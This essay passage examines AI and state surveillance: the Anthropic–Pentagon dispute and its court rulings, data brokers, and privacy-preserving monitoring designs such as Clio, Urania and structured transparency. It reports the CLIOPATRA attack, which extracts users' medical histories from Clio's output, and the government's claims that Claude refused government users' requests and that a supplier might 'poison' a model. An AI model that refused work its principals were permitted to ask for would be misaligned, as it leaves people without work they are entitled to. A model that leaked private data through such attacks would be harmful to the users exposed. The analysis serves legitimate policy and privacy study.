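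Surveillance states have also depended on large numbers of people, who sometimes do the work badly. The official from Xinjiang said that colleagues eventually stopped marking many people as suspicious. They asked leading questions, such as whether a farmer had been in the fields all week, and recorded that everything was fine. The official did not know whether they did this out of conscience or tiredness, but it probably kept some people out of the camps. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying facial recognition. A language model could take over the questioning as well, without getting tired, and whoever controlled it could check that it followed instructions.

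## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over domestic surveillance

An AI company can refuse to let a government use its model for surveillance. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits from its terms for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. One limit barred mass surveillance of Americans, and the other barred lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control. The government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government could legally do so.

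### From contract terms to a blacklist

Most of what is known about the negotiations comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026). US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser terms of use. By January 2026 those terms allowed agencies to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but kept the two limits.

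Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the written limits. It cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and it cannot alter or switch off a model that the Pentagon has installed. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. Anthropic caught the consultant in Mali and the Iranian security units by monitoring its users, but it could not monitor its own government in the same way.

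The dispute then developed in six steps:

1. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new military platform. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two limits.
2. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract.
3. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would label it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits.
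4. On 26 February Amodei refused in public.
5. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work that had nothing to do with the military.
6. On 4 March Anthropic received the formal notice. That morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the memorandum justifying the label, e-mailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

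Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential. The Pentagon also had an alternative in OpenAI, which made its own deal with the department within hours of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

### Two rulings under two laws

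Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but held that it had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. Some of the best evidence for this came from the government's own papers. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by acting before Anthropic had a chance to answer the allegations.

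The label also failed in court. The statute Hegseth cited, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, which the law required Hegseth to consider. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

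The government's explanation had changed by then. In March it had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not do this, government lawyers argued that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin noted that any supplier could do the same and that the Pentagon tests each new model before installing it. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

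The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief that the Pentagon had issued a separate designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security. In April the court said the petition raised "novel and difficult questions", but refused to suspend the designation while it considered them. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

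On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad.

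Lin had given such incidents less weight. The refusals she examined affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned how a contractor was using Claude, but the company did nothing to stop it, and Amodei confirmed he had no objection.

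| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic, and the label under § 3252 | The exclusion of Claude under § 4713 |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No, because nothing suggested that it would commit sabotage | Yes, because Claude might not do what the military needed |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
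| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes |

The rulings can stand together because each court reviewed different measures under a different law, and neither court binds the other. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but it may not use § 3252 to do this or forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic in other business. Justice Department lawyers had already conceded to the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

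The two courts' accounts of the government's motive are harder to reconcile, though the difference in the measures may explain part of the disagreement. A refused contract term is a plausible reason for the Pentagon to stop using a product, but it doesn't explain an order barring military suppliers from buying from or selling to Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply to many other AI companies. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other such models. If opacity and a lack of trust are enough, the Pentagon could exclude any AI company it has a dispute with. Judge Karen Henderson criticised Hegseth's decision at the same hearing and dissented in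 September.

The litigation continues. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (20 November 2026), Morse judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government has also appealed against Lin's March order temporarily blocking the measures. The parties had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

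### What "lawful" leaves open

An "all lawful uses" clause would make illegal surveillance a breach of contract, but Amodei objected that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The clearest example is the trade in personal data.

Phone apps and websites record where people go and what they read. Companies called data brokers buy these records, combine them and sell them. *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War?* (Langlotz, Zegart and colleagues, 2026) presents five Stanford scholars' views on the dispute. One of them, the privacy researcher Jennifer King, points out that the federal government buys data from these brokers and doesn't need a warrant to do so.

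American law restricts how the government gets such information directly. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search, and in *Chatrie* the Supreme Court treated obtaining location histories from Google as a search. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally bars telephone and internet companies from giving customers' records to the government without legal process. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the records that agencies may keep on how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with an exception for law enforcement.

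These laws leave a gap because the 1986 Act doesn't cover most data brokers, and it lets the companies it does cover sell many records, though not the contents of messages, to private buyers. Government agencies can then buy from a broker records that they would need a court order to demand from a phone company. The Supreme Court has not decided whether buying data counts as a search. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told Congress that it did not think it needed a warrant to buy Americans' location data. The NSA, also part of the Pentagon, acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet activity in a letter released in January 2024.

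Someone who buys a list of locations still has to interpret it, because such lists often identify phones by number and not by name. But if a phone spends every night at one house and every weekday at one school, it probably belongs to a teacher who lives in that house. Visits to a clinic or a mosque add details about the person's health or religion, and browsing records add details about their politics.

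Suppose that an analyst needs an hour to compile such a file. Files on 260 million American adults would take

260,000,000 hours ÷ 1,800 working hours a year ≈ 144,000 analysts

for a year. If a language model could do each one for ten cents, the whole set would cost $26 million. These figures are invented, but they show how a law can leave a practice alone for decades because nobody could afford to do it to everyone. Curtis Langlotz, another of the Stanford contributors, asks whether the rules written for human analysts should still apply when AI can do the work of thousands of them.

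Some of the files would also be wrong, because families share phones and neighbours live close together. A person named in one might never learn why an official took an interest in them. No judge has to approve the purchase, and the agency's own staff decide when to open a file.

The word "lawful" also leaves open who interprets the law. Judges repeatedly approved the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, which the Oversight Board later found had no legal basis. A supplier that had promised in 2012 to support all lawful uses would have had little ground for refusing to help with the program.

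Anthropic's own wording has a similar weakness. Langlotz observes that the public probably understands "mass surveillance" more broadly than federal regulations do. A ban on "mass surveillance" might stop an agency from collecting data on citizens' behaviour while still letting the agency buy the same data from a broker and analyse it. A company that wants to prevent this should name purchased data in the contract.

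Lin's ruling mentions no Pentagon plan to compile files on Americans, so there is no programme to judge by its results. The dispute was about what the department would be free to do.

Congress could close much of the gap. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. The bill would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it. King reports that Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bipartisan bill in early 2026 to limit such purchases for domestic intelligence. Campaigners were still pressing for limits in November in the talks on renewing Section 702.

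Unlike an advertiser, the American government can arrest people or put them on a watch list. This weakens a common defence of the purchases, that it would be odd to forbid only the American government from buying data that advertisers and foreign governments can buy. Restricting what brokers may sell to anybody would be a better response to foreign buying. With such laws in place, Anthropic could accept "all lawful uses" with much less concern about surveillance, although the argument about weapons would remain.

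### Who should decide

Amy Zegart, a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, makes the case for the government in the collection by Langlotz and colleagues. She argues that protecting citizens' lives is the state's most essential role, and that nobody elected Anthropic, which has its own values and financial interests. She compares the company to the maker of a part for the F-35 fighter that demands a say in how pilots use the aircraft. She also calls its talk of mass surveillance "misleading fear-mongering", arguing that the Pentagon directs its intelligence work at foreigners and must follow laws and oversight procedures.

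The D.C. Circuit's majority took a similar view, holding that balancing the risks is up to the president and the defence secretary. Hobbes would have agreed, since he left the choice of means to the sovereign. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that if the military depends on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses, commanders can't be sure what the product will do when they need it.

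That worry is reasonable. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No military could accept that during a missile attack. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond the limits in its terms.

The best answer to Zegart is that a company can refuse to sell something without controlling the buyer. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to one. Similarly, the maker of an aircraft part may decline the next order even though it has no right to ground the fleet. Zegart's assurance about foreign targets is also incomplete, since the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency have both bought data on Americans. The elected government also includes Congress,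 which has never voted to let the Pentagon compile files on everyone.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supports Anthropic, argues that the state should not penalise a company for declining to conduct mass surveillance. The D.C. Circuit's docket lists one brief for the government, from Thayer, and briefs for Anthropic from more than a dozen groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, former military leaders, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

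Defenders of a right to refuse see it as an ordinary check, like a doctor's refusal to take part in an interrogation. It matters most when the law is out of date, because a company can act at once, while Congress may take years. A surveillance state needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can slow it down by refusing, as the tired officials in Xinjiang did in a small way when they recorded that everything was fine.

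But a company's refusal is a weak protection and can't take the place of a law, because it fails as soon as another supplier agrees. Anthropic had already given up most of its other restrictions and could give up these too, without asking the public. OpenAI replaced Anthropic within hours. King believes OpenAI followed Anthropic in refusing to allow domestic surveillance because the idea was so unpopular, but she adds that Palantir willingly sells the government similar services.

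Companies' power to refuse could also become too great, because only a few of them make the most capable models. If they all refused to help with a search that Congress had authorised and a judge had approved, they really would be overruling the public. Michele Elam, a humanities professor at Stanford, concludes that neither presidents nor chief executives should settle such questions alone, and wants legislators, courts, researchers and civil society involved.

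Langlotz offers the most sensible division of responsibility. The government should buy whichever product serves it best, and companies should not determine military strategy, but the government should not threaten a company's existence because it dislikes the company's values. Even Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. A fair rule would let a supplier set limits before it signs a contract and let the Pentagon buy elsewhere if it rejects them. Once the contract is signed, the supplier should keep to the agreed terms during an operation. The government should not punish the supplier in unrelated markets.

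Current law protects only part of this arrangement. Lin's ruling protects a company's right to criticise the government in public. As Guariglia (2026) points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, the ruling leaves open whether a company's choice of how others may use its product is itself protected speech. The D.C. Circuit's ruling allows the Pentagon to exclude a company for making that choice. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether he could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits.

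### Trust and the search for attackers

The same government needs AI companies' help to find people planning to launch cyberattacks or make biological weapons. That help is mostly voluntary in the United States, so a company has to consider what officials will do with a user's name once they have it. They could add it to purchased records of the user's movements and keep the file long after they stop suspecting that person.

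A company that distrusted the government could protect its users by learning less about them. For example, Anthropic could offer more customers the no-retention agreements it already has with some businesses. But this would protect attackers as much as other users. A company that feared the government might instead hand over whatever officials asked for, breaking its privacy promises to users.

Trade associations told Judge Lin's court that their members worried about being treated like Anthropic, without any findings or process. A group of 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professionals from debating catastrophic misuse, and monitoring depends on their expertise. These statements come from Anthropic's supporters in a lawsuit, and nobody has measured whether companies now share less information.

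Anthropic and the government continued to cooperate during the dispute. In April, while the two were in court, the company briefed officials on the hacking capabilities of its Mythos model and gave government partners access to it. News reports said the NSA had begun using it. Both sides gained from making important software safer, and the work did not require Anthropic to expose its customers.

Referring users to the police is a greater demand on a company, because a mistake harms the customer. The government would have a stronger claim to that help if it accepted legal limits on its own conduct. It could promise to use a referral only to investigate the reported threat, and Congress could require a court order before an agency buys data about the person named. A company would also find it easier to trust officials to keep to those limits if it could refuse other surveillance work without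 risking its business.

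## Designs and rules that would limit what the monitor learns and does

Outsiders can rarely check whether officials keep a promise to use a suspect's name only to investigate a reported threat. Some computer scientists therefore want to limit what officials can learn, so that a search for a poisoner identifies the poisoner and reveals nothing about anyone else. Lawyers tend to rely more on rules about who may search, for what purpose and for how long. A monitoring system would need both kinds of limit, because people must still decide which searches are justified, and officials will remember what a search reveals whatever the rules are.

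### Structured transparency

Structured transparency is technical and institutional design that lets an inspector learn one permitted fact and nothing else. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, give the ancient example of the secret ballot, which lets officials count votes without learning how anybody voted. Most everyday checks disclose more than they need to. Someone who shows a driving licence to enter a bar only has to prove their age, but the doorman can read everything else on the card, copy it and use the details for something else. Appointing a supervisor to watch the doorman would expose the card to another person.

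Suppose that the police arrest a man with a homemade toxin and find on his phone the e-mail addresses of five people who seem to have helped him. A judge approves a warrant for any accounts those five hold with an AI company that has ten million customers. The police don't want to tell the company whom they suspect, and the company doesn't want to hand over its customer list. Trask and colleagues divide the design of such an exchange into five parts:

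1. Input privacy hides each side's data while computers compare it. Both sides encrypt their lists in a way that still allows matching. The police never see the customer list, and the company sees none of the five addresses unless there is a match.
2. Output privacy limits what anyone can work out from the answer. If two addresses match, the police also learn that the other three are not registered. They could reconstruct much of the customer list by submitting millions of guesses, so the system has to limit how many addresses they can try.
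3. Input verification establishes that the data is genuine. The judge signs the five addresses digitally, and the system rejects any that a detective adds later. The company must also prove that it has supplied its real customer list, or it could protect a favoured customer by leaving them out.
4. Output verification establishes that the computers ran the approved comparison and reported the result correctly. An auditor can check this without seeing the addresses.
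5. Flow governance settles who can change the arrangement. If the court, the company and a privacy regulator each hold part of a key, the police can't raise the limit from five addresses to five million by themselves.

Ben Garfinkel, one of Trask's co-authors, described a similar search in a 2018 talk. When someone robs three banks, the police may collect the records of every phone that used a mobile mast near each bank and look for a number that appears all three times. These records can cover tens of thousands of people. Cryptographers showed in 2014 how to extract only the numbers on all three lists. Garfinkel also believed that Estonia's government had used such a method to detect tax fraud without collecting companies' private accounts.

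The mathematics can't replace trust altogether. *Syft 0.5* (2021) describes software for such exchanges, and one of the software's checks relied on the credibility of whoever had issued a participant's credentials. Similarly, if a corrupt court official signed a list of journalists, the system would work as designed and search for them.

A more basic limit is that the example depends on the police already having five addresses. To find an attacker nobody suspects, a system has to examine what people write. Encryption could hide the conversations from the police while a classifier checked them, but the classifier would still make mistakes, so the system would give the police the names of innocent people. The excellent classifier in the earlier example flagged about 1,000 innocent users for every plotter. Structured transparency therefore protects people well when the police learn only that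 an address appears in a warrant, but much less well when they learn that somebody seems dangerous.

### Clio and the study of patterns

Anthropic built a system in 2024 for studying conversations without having its staff read them. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*, it works in five steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and summarises it, leaving out names and other private details.
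2. Software groups summaries with similar meanings.
3. The system discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations.
4. Claude gives each remaining group a title and a short description.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information. Analysts see what is left, such as a group of people asking for help with traffic planning.

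Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 invented conversations in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% to the right one of 20 topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. On invented conversations about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, information that could identify a person or small group appeared in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. An AI model did the scoring. It had been right 98% of the time on a separate set of examples, but it might miss the same clues as the model that wrote the summaries.

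This protection applies when Anthropic uses Clio for research. In safety investigations, the company turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that employees get no access to raw conversations, but this assurance does not cover those investigations. The investigations have been useful, as when Clio found a network of automated accounts producing text to manipulate search results, although no single conversation broke the rules. But the same software can analyse groups of users or identify individuals, depending on a few settings and who has permission to change them.

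A government could also easily afford to run Clio. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a billion would cost about $490,000 at that rate. In its private form, however, Clio would not find a lone bioweapon maker. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for detecting a single case of extreme misuse, because it identifies only patterns that many conversations share.

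Stronger privacy guarantees would make it even harder to find one dangerous person. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe a system that does a similar job with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a result. Urania picks keywords for the conversations in each group, adds random noise to the counts, and has a model write the description from the most common keywords alone. For any possible result,

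P(result with your conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

where e is about 2.718, and ε and δ are numbers that set the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, including your conversation can make a result at most about 11% more likely.

Differential privacy hides the influence of any one person, so it suits statistics about millions of users but cannot reliably pick out one of them. Suppose an agency wants an alarm to sound 99% of the time when a certain plotter's conversation is in the data. Even with a weaker guarantee, where ε is 1 and δ is zero, the alarm would also have to sound at least 36% of the time (0.99 ÷ 2.718) when the conversation was not there.

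*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes that Urania's guarantee covers only single conversations, and that its developers left protecting all of a user's conversations together for future work. For someone with 100 conversations, the limit in the first example could rise from e^0.1 to e^10, or about 22,000, which is too high to provide real protection.

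Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) reports that three outside research groups each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. According to its appendix, specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed. They did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

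Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) got a less reassuring result in *CLIOPATRA*, when they attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers using invented medical conversations. If they knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the medical history in up to 65% of cases, though fewer conversations were vulnerable when the system analysed more of them. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one. The Imperial test is good evidence of protection against an inquisitive member of the public, but much weaker evidence of protection against a foreign intelligence service.

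Keeping conversations hidden also makes mistakes harder to catch. Anthropic warns that its tool sometimes interprets conversations too negatively. If a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor. This produces a misleading statistic in a research study, but in a police system it could produce an accusation that no one could check without opening the conversation.

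### Garfinkel's sniffer dog

Garfinkel also argued more broadly in a 2018 talk that automation could make surveillance less intrusive. A police officer who suspects that a bag contains a bomb can open it and see everything inside, or leave it closed and learn nothing. With a sniffer dog, the officer opens the bag only if the dog barks, so an accurate dog protects both the passengers and the privacy of people without bombs. Software could screen messages in the same way, with a person brought in only when it found something.

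Garfinkel adds that software would not look up a former partner. Some NSA employees did this often enough that the agency had a nickname for it, "LoveInt". Software can record everything it does. Auditors can examine one program instead of thousands of officers and measure how often it is wrong.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) sees a danger in the same development, because AI removes the labour cost that used to limit mass spying. He and Garfinkel could both be right. A sniffer dog makes each search less intrusive, but with unlimited free dogs the police could search every bag in the country every day.

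The comparison to a drug-sniffing dog also makes the software seem less intrusive than it is. In 2005 the US Supreme Court held in *Illinois v. Caballes* that a dog's sniff of a lawfully stopped car was not a search, because it disclosed only the presence of drugs that nobody had a right to possess. Questions about toxins are usually legal, so a classifier that flags them discloses lawful thoughts. Justice David Souter pointed out in dissent that dogs make mistakes, and classifiers do too. Garfinkel notes that people can hear a dog bark. A scan of stored conversations is silent, and the person it flags may never find out.

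Garfinkel also argued that an algorithm is less of a black box than a human brain, because people can often read its source code. People can read a simple rule this way, but a large language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like a set of instructions. Software still has an advantage, because a tester can run a model on 10,000 sample conversations and count its errors, which nobody could do with a detective. But Bellaby (2024), in *The ethical problems of ‘intelligence–AI’*, argues that the secrecy of intelligence agencies prevents outsiders from scrutinising their AI, and prevents the public from knowing or challenging how agencies use its information. At such agencies, software therefore has this advantage only if the law lets outsiders test it.

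### When only a machine reads

Richard Posner, the judge who favoured light review of security measures, argued in 2005 that a computer sifting through data cannot by itself invade privacy, because a computer is not a person. Software doesn't gossip or feel contempt, and most people already let a spam filter scan their e-mail.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018), reached the opposite conclusion about cameras in Bavaria that compared passing cars' number plates with police lists. It held that the check interfered with the rights of every driver whose plate was recorded, even when there was no match and the system deleted the data at once. The court said automation "does not change anything", except that it greatly expands what the police can do. The court departed from its own 2008 ruling and split five to two on this point.

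The court distinguished plate readers from speed cameras. Speed cameras monitor every car but record a person's data only when there is a match, which makes them similar to Garfinkel's dog. A scan of AI conversations is usually more like a plate reader, because each conversation is linked to an identifiable account from the start. A company could reduce the intrusion by separating names from conversations and reconnecting them only after a serious flag.

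The German court has the better argument. Unlike a spam filter, which serves the person whose mail it reads, a police scan looks for a reason to act against that person. Software intrudes on someone's privacy when it can link its findings to them and set off consequences, as a scan that can lead to a police visit does. The intrusion is still smaller than if an officer had read the message, because no stranger has learned about the user's illness or marriage. A state needs a good reason for such a scan, and it may need a stronger one before a person opens the conversation.

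The chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech or reading because they fear the consequences, would not disappear either. In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs fell suddenly after Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. Readers could not know whether a person or a computer would notice them. Other news could have contributed to the fall, and looking something up differs from confiding in a chatbot. But people plausibly respond more to what might happen to them than to who does the reading. A chemistry teacher preparing a lesson on nerve agents may not mind software reading her questions but would still worry that its mistake could bring the police to her school.

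People will probably also hold back more when more subjects are risky. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) describes hypothetical AI systems that detect shoplifting, littering or jaywalking and immediately issue a fine, and that could enforce any other rule the same way. Under such a system, people would have to be careful about everything. If a scan covered only weapons of mass destruction, and people had reason to believe this, they could talk freely about nearly everything else.

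### Rules about who may search, and why

Giving people those grounds is mainly a job for institutions. Independent authorisation stops officials from searching for private or political reasons, as the FBI agent who looked up 19,000 campaign donors did. It fails when a judge hears only from the agency, or approves a broad instruction without seeing the names it produces. Judges also need a standard to apply, such as probable cause or reasonable suspicion. Garfinkel observes that such standards imply some level of probability, which anyone could measure for software, though nobody measures it for human officers. If an agency had to tell the judge that only one flagged user in 1,000 was a plotter, the judge could see that a flag alone was a poor reason to read a user's conversation.

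To prevent function creep, a statute could set a closed list of purposes. It could limit a scan to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and to cyberattacks that endanger lives, and forbid officials to use anything else they find, except in an emergency. Such a list fails if its wording is vague. In its 2008 ruling on number plates, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court objected that the legal purposes were drafted so loosely that the police could have used the cameras to follow people's movements. Officials can also stretch a definition, as officials in Xinjiang did when they called quarrelsome neighbours extremists. A legislature can also lengthen the list, as Congress did when it added drug trafficking to Section 702.

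Deletion protects people from a thief, a curious employee or a later government that targets different people. It fails if anyone has made a copy, or if a risk score remains after the conversation is deleted. Other legal duties can also override it. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete, because they might be evidence in a copyright lawsuit. Deleting too early can also hurt a wrongly accused person, who may need the full conversation to show that a threatening sentence came from a story. A sensible rule would require deleting unflagged material quickly and keeping flagged material until any appeal is over.

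Tamper-evident logs make searches harder to hide. Each entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry, so an altered entry no longer matches the codes that follow. If the agency regularly gives the latest code to an outside body, it also can't rewrite the whole log unnoticed. But a log doesn't record an official photographing a screen, and recording an improper search doesn't help unless someone reads the log. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, describes the existing cryptographic tools for such logs as brittle and says that public bodies almost never deploy AI with technical safeguards switched on by default.

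Notice and remedy stop a false accusation from following someone for years. But notice would also warn a real plotter, so agencies ask to delay it, and a delay can become permanent. A law could set a deadline, perhaps six months after an official opens a conversation, and require a judge to approve each extension. If agencies had to notify every innocent person whose conversation an official had opened, the public could count the notices to learn how many false positives the system produced. An apology is not an adequate remedy without the cleared record and payment that Nozick's principle would require.

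Outside audit prevents an agency from judging its own work, but the agency often chooses what the auditors see. The threat model for Anthropic's privacy audit covered data shared with outside researchers, and excluded the company's internal use of the tool and the security of its computers. That was reasonable for a research project but would be far too narrow for a police system. Auditors should be able to plant test conversations, some imitating plotters and others imitating innocent novelists or virologists, and count how many of each the system flags. A president or minister can also weaken an audit body by leaving its seats empty, as happened to the US Oversight Board.

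Expiry dates keep an emergency power from outlasting the emergency, and they make the government show results when it asks for renewal. They fail when renewal becomes a routine vote or when, as with Section 702, existing approvals keep the programme running after the law has lapsed. The computers and stored data also remain after the power expires. An expiry clause should therefore specify what happens to them, for example by requiring the agency to destroy the data unless the legislature votes to keep it.

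Splitting control stops any one office from misusing the system. Suppose that five bodies hold parts of a key and that each has a 10% chance of giving in to an improper request. If their decisions are unrelated and any three can unlock the system, the chance of misuse falls to

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

If five bodies each had a 10% chance of giving in to an improper request, and decided independently, requiring all five to approve would reduce the risk to one in 100,000. But if each body also had a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a proper request, 41% of proper requests would fail. If one leader appoints all five bodies, they may all give in together, and the risk of approving an improper request could return to 10%. The bodies should therefore owe their positions to different people, such as a court, the legislature's opposition and the company.

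### A government that can change the rules

The hardest objection to all these safeguards is that a government able to build the system can also rewrite its rules. It can appoint friendlier judges, add to the list of permitted purposes and renew the power every time it expires. Barez and colleagues cite Britain, where the Investigatory Powers Act continued to permit bulk interception even though the European Court of Human Rights condemned the earlier system. However, the Act also strengthened oversight by requiring a judicial commissioner to approve each warrant. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes checks and balances for AI but acknowledges that they presuppose a system of government "capable of distributing power". In Xinjiang, for example, any logs or audits would have gone to the same authorities who ran the camps.

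Many countries keep armies and police forces without becoming dictatorships, even though governments could misuse both, so defenders of monitoring can fairly argue that abuse is not inevitable. Monitoring has a special danger, though, because a government can use it to identify which journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians are organising to resist a change in the rules, and the other safeguards depend on these same people.

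Courts can restrain a government even when it is fighting terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, German police searched personal records for Islamist "sleepers", people who might be waiting to carry out an attack. *Data Screening of Muslim Sleepers Unconstitutional* (2019) reports that the Constitutional Court ruled against this preventive screening in April 2006, more than four years after the attacks. Other rulings have had faster effects. The day after the court published its later decision on number plates, Lower Saxony's data protection commissioner demanded that the state shut down a trial system for measuring drivers' speed, according to LfD Niedersachsen's *Landesbeauftragte fordert* (2019). A constitutional right is also harder to repeal than an ordinary law, though judges can alter its meaning, as the court's change of mind between 2008 and 2018 shows.

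Cryptography can protect old records even if a minister orders officials to ignore the law, because they can't decrypt the records once independent bodies have destroyed their parts of the key. But the minister could still order AI companies to install a new system without these safeguards, which would collect everything people wrote from then on. Installing it would take engineers, money and the companies' cooperation, which would give opponents some time to notice and object.

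The most reliable protection is to limit the data and access that a bad government could inherit. As software becomes cheaper to write, access to data becomes the main obstacle to surveillance, so it matters more whether a state has already collected everyone's conversations or has a permanent connection to the companies that hold them. Critics may argue that such limits no longer help much, since one consultant in Mali built a national surveillance platform with Claude's help, but that platform depended on data from the country's mobile operators.

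Building nothing is also risky because, as Bostrom fears, a government might rush to build something much worse after an attack. The warrant search described earlier would be safer to have ready than an archive. If a future government stopped requiring a judge's signature, it could quickly find the accounts of people it could already name, but it would not gain a record of what everyone else had said. If the companies also deleted old conversations promptly, the government could demand little history from them.
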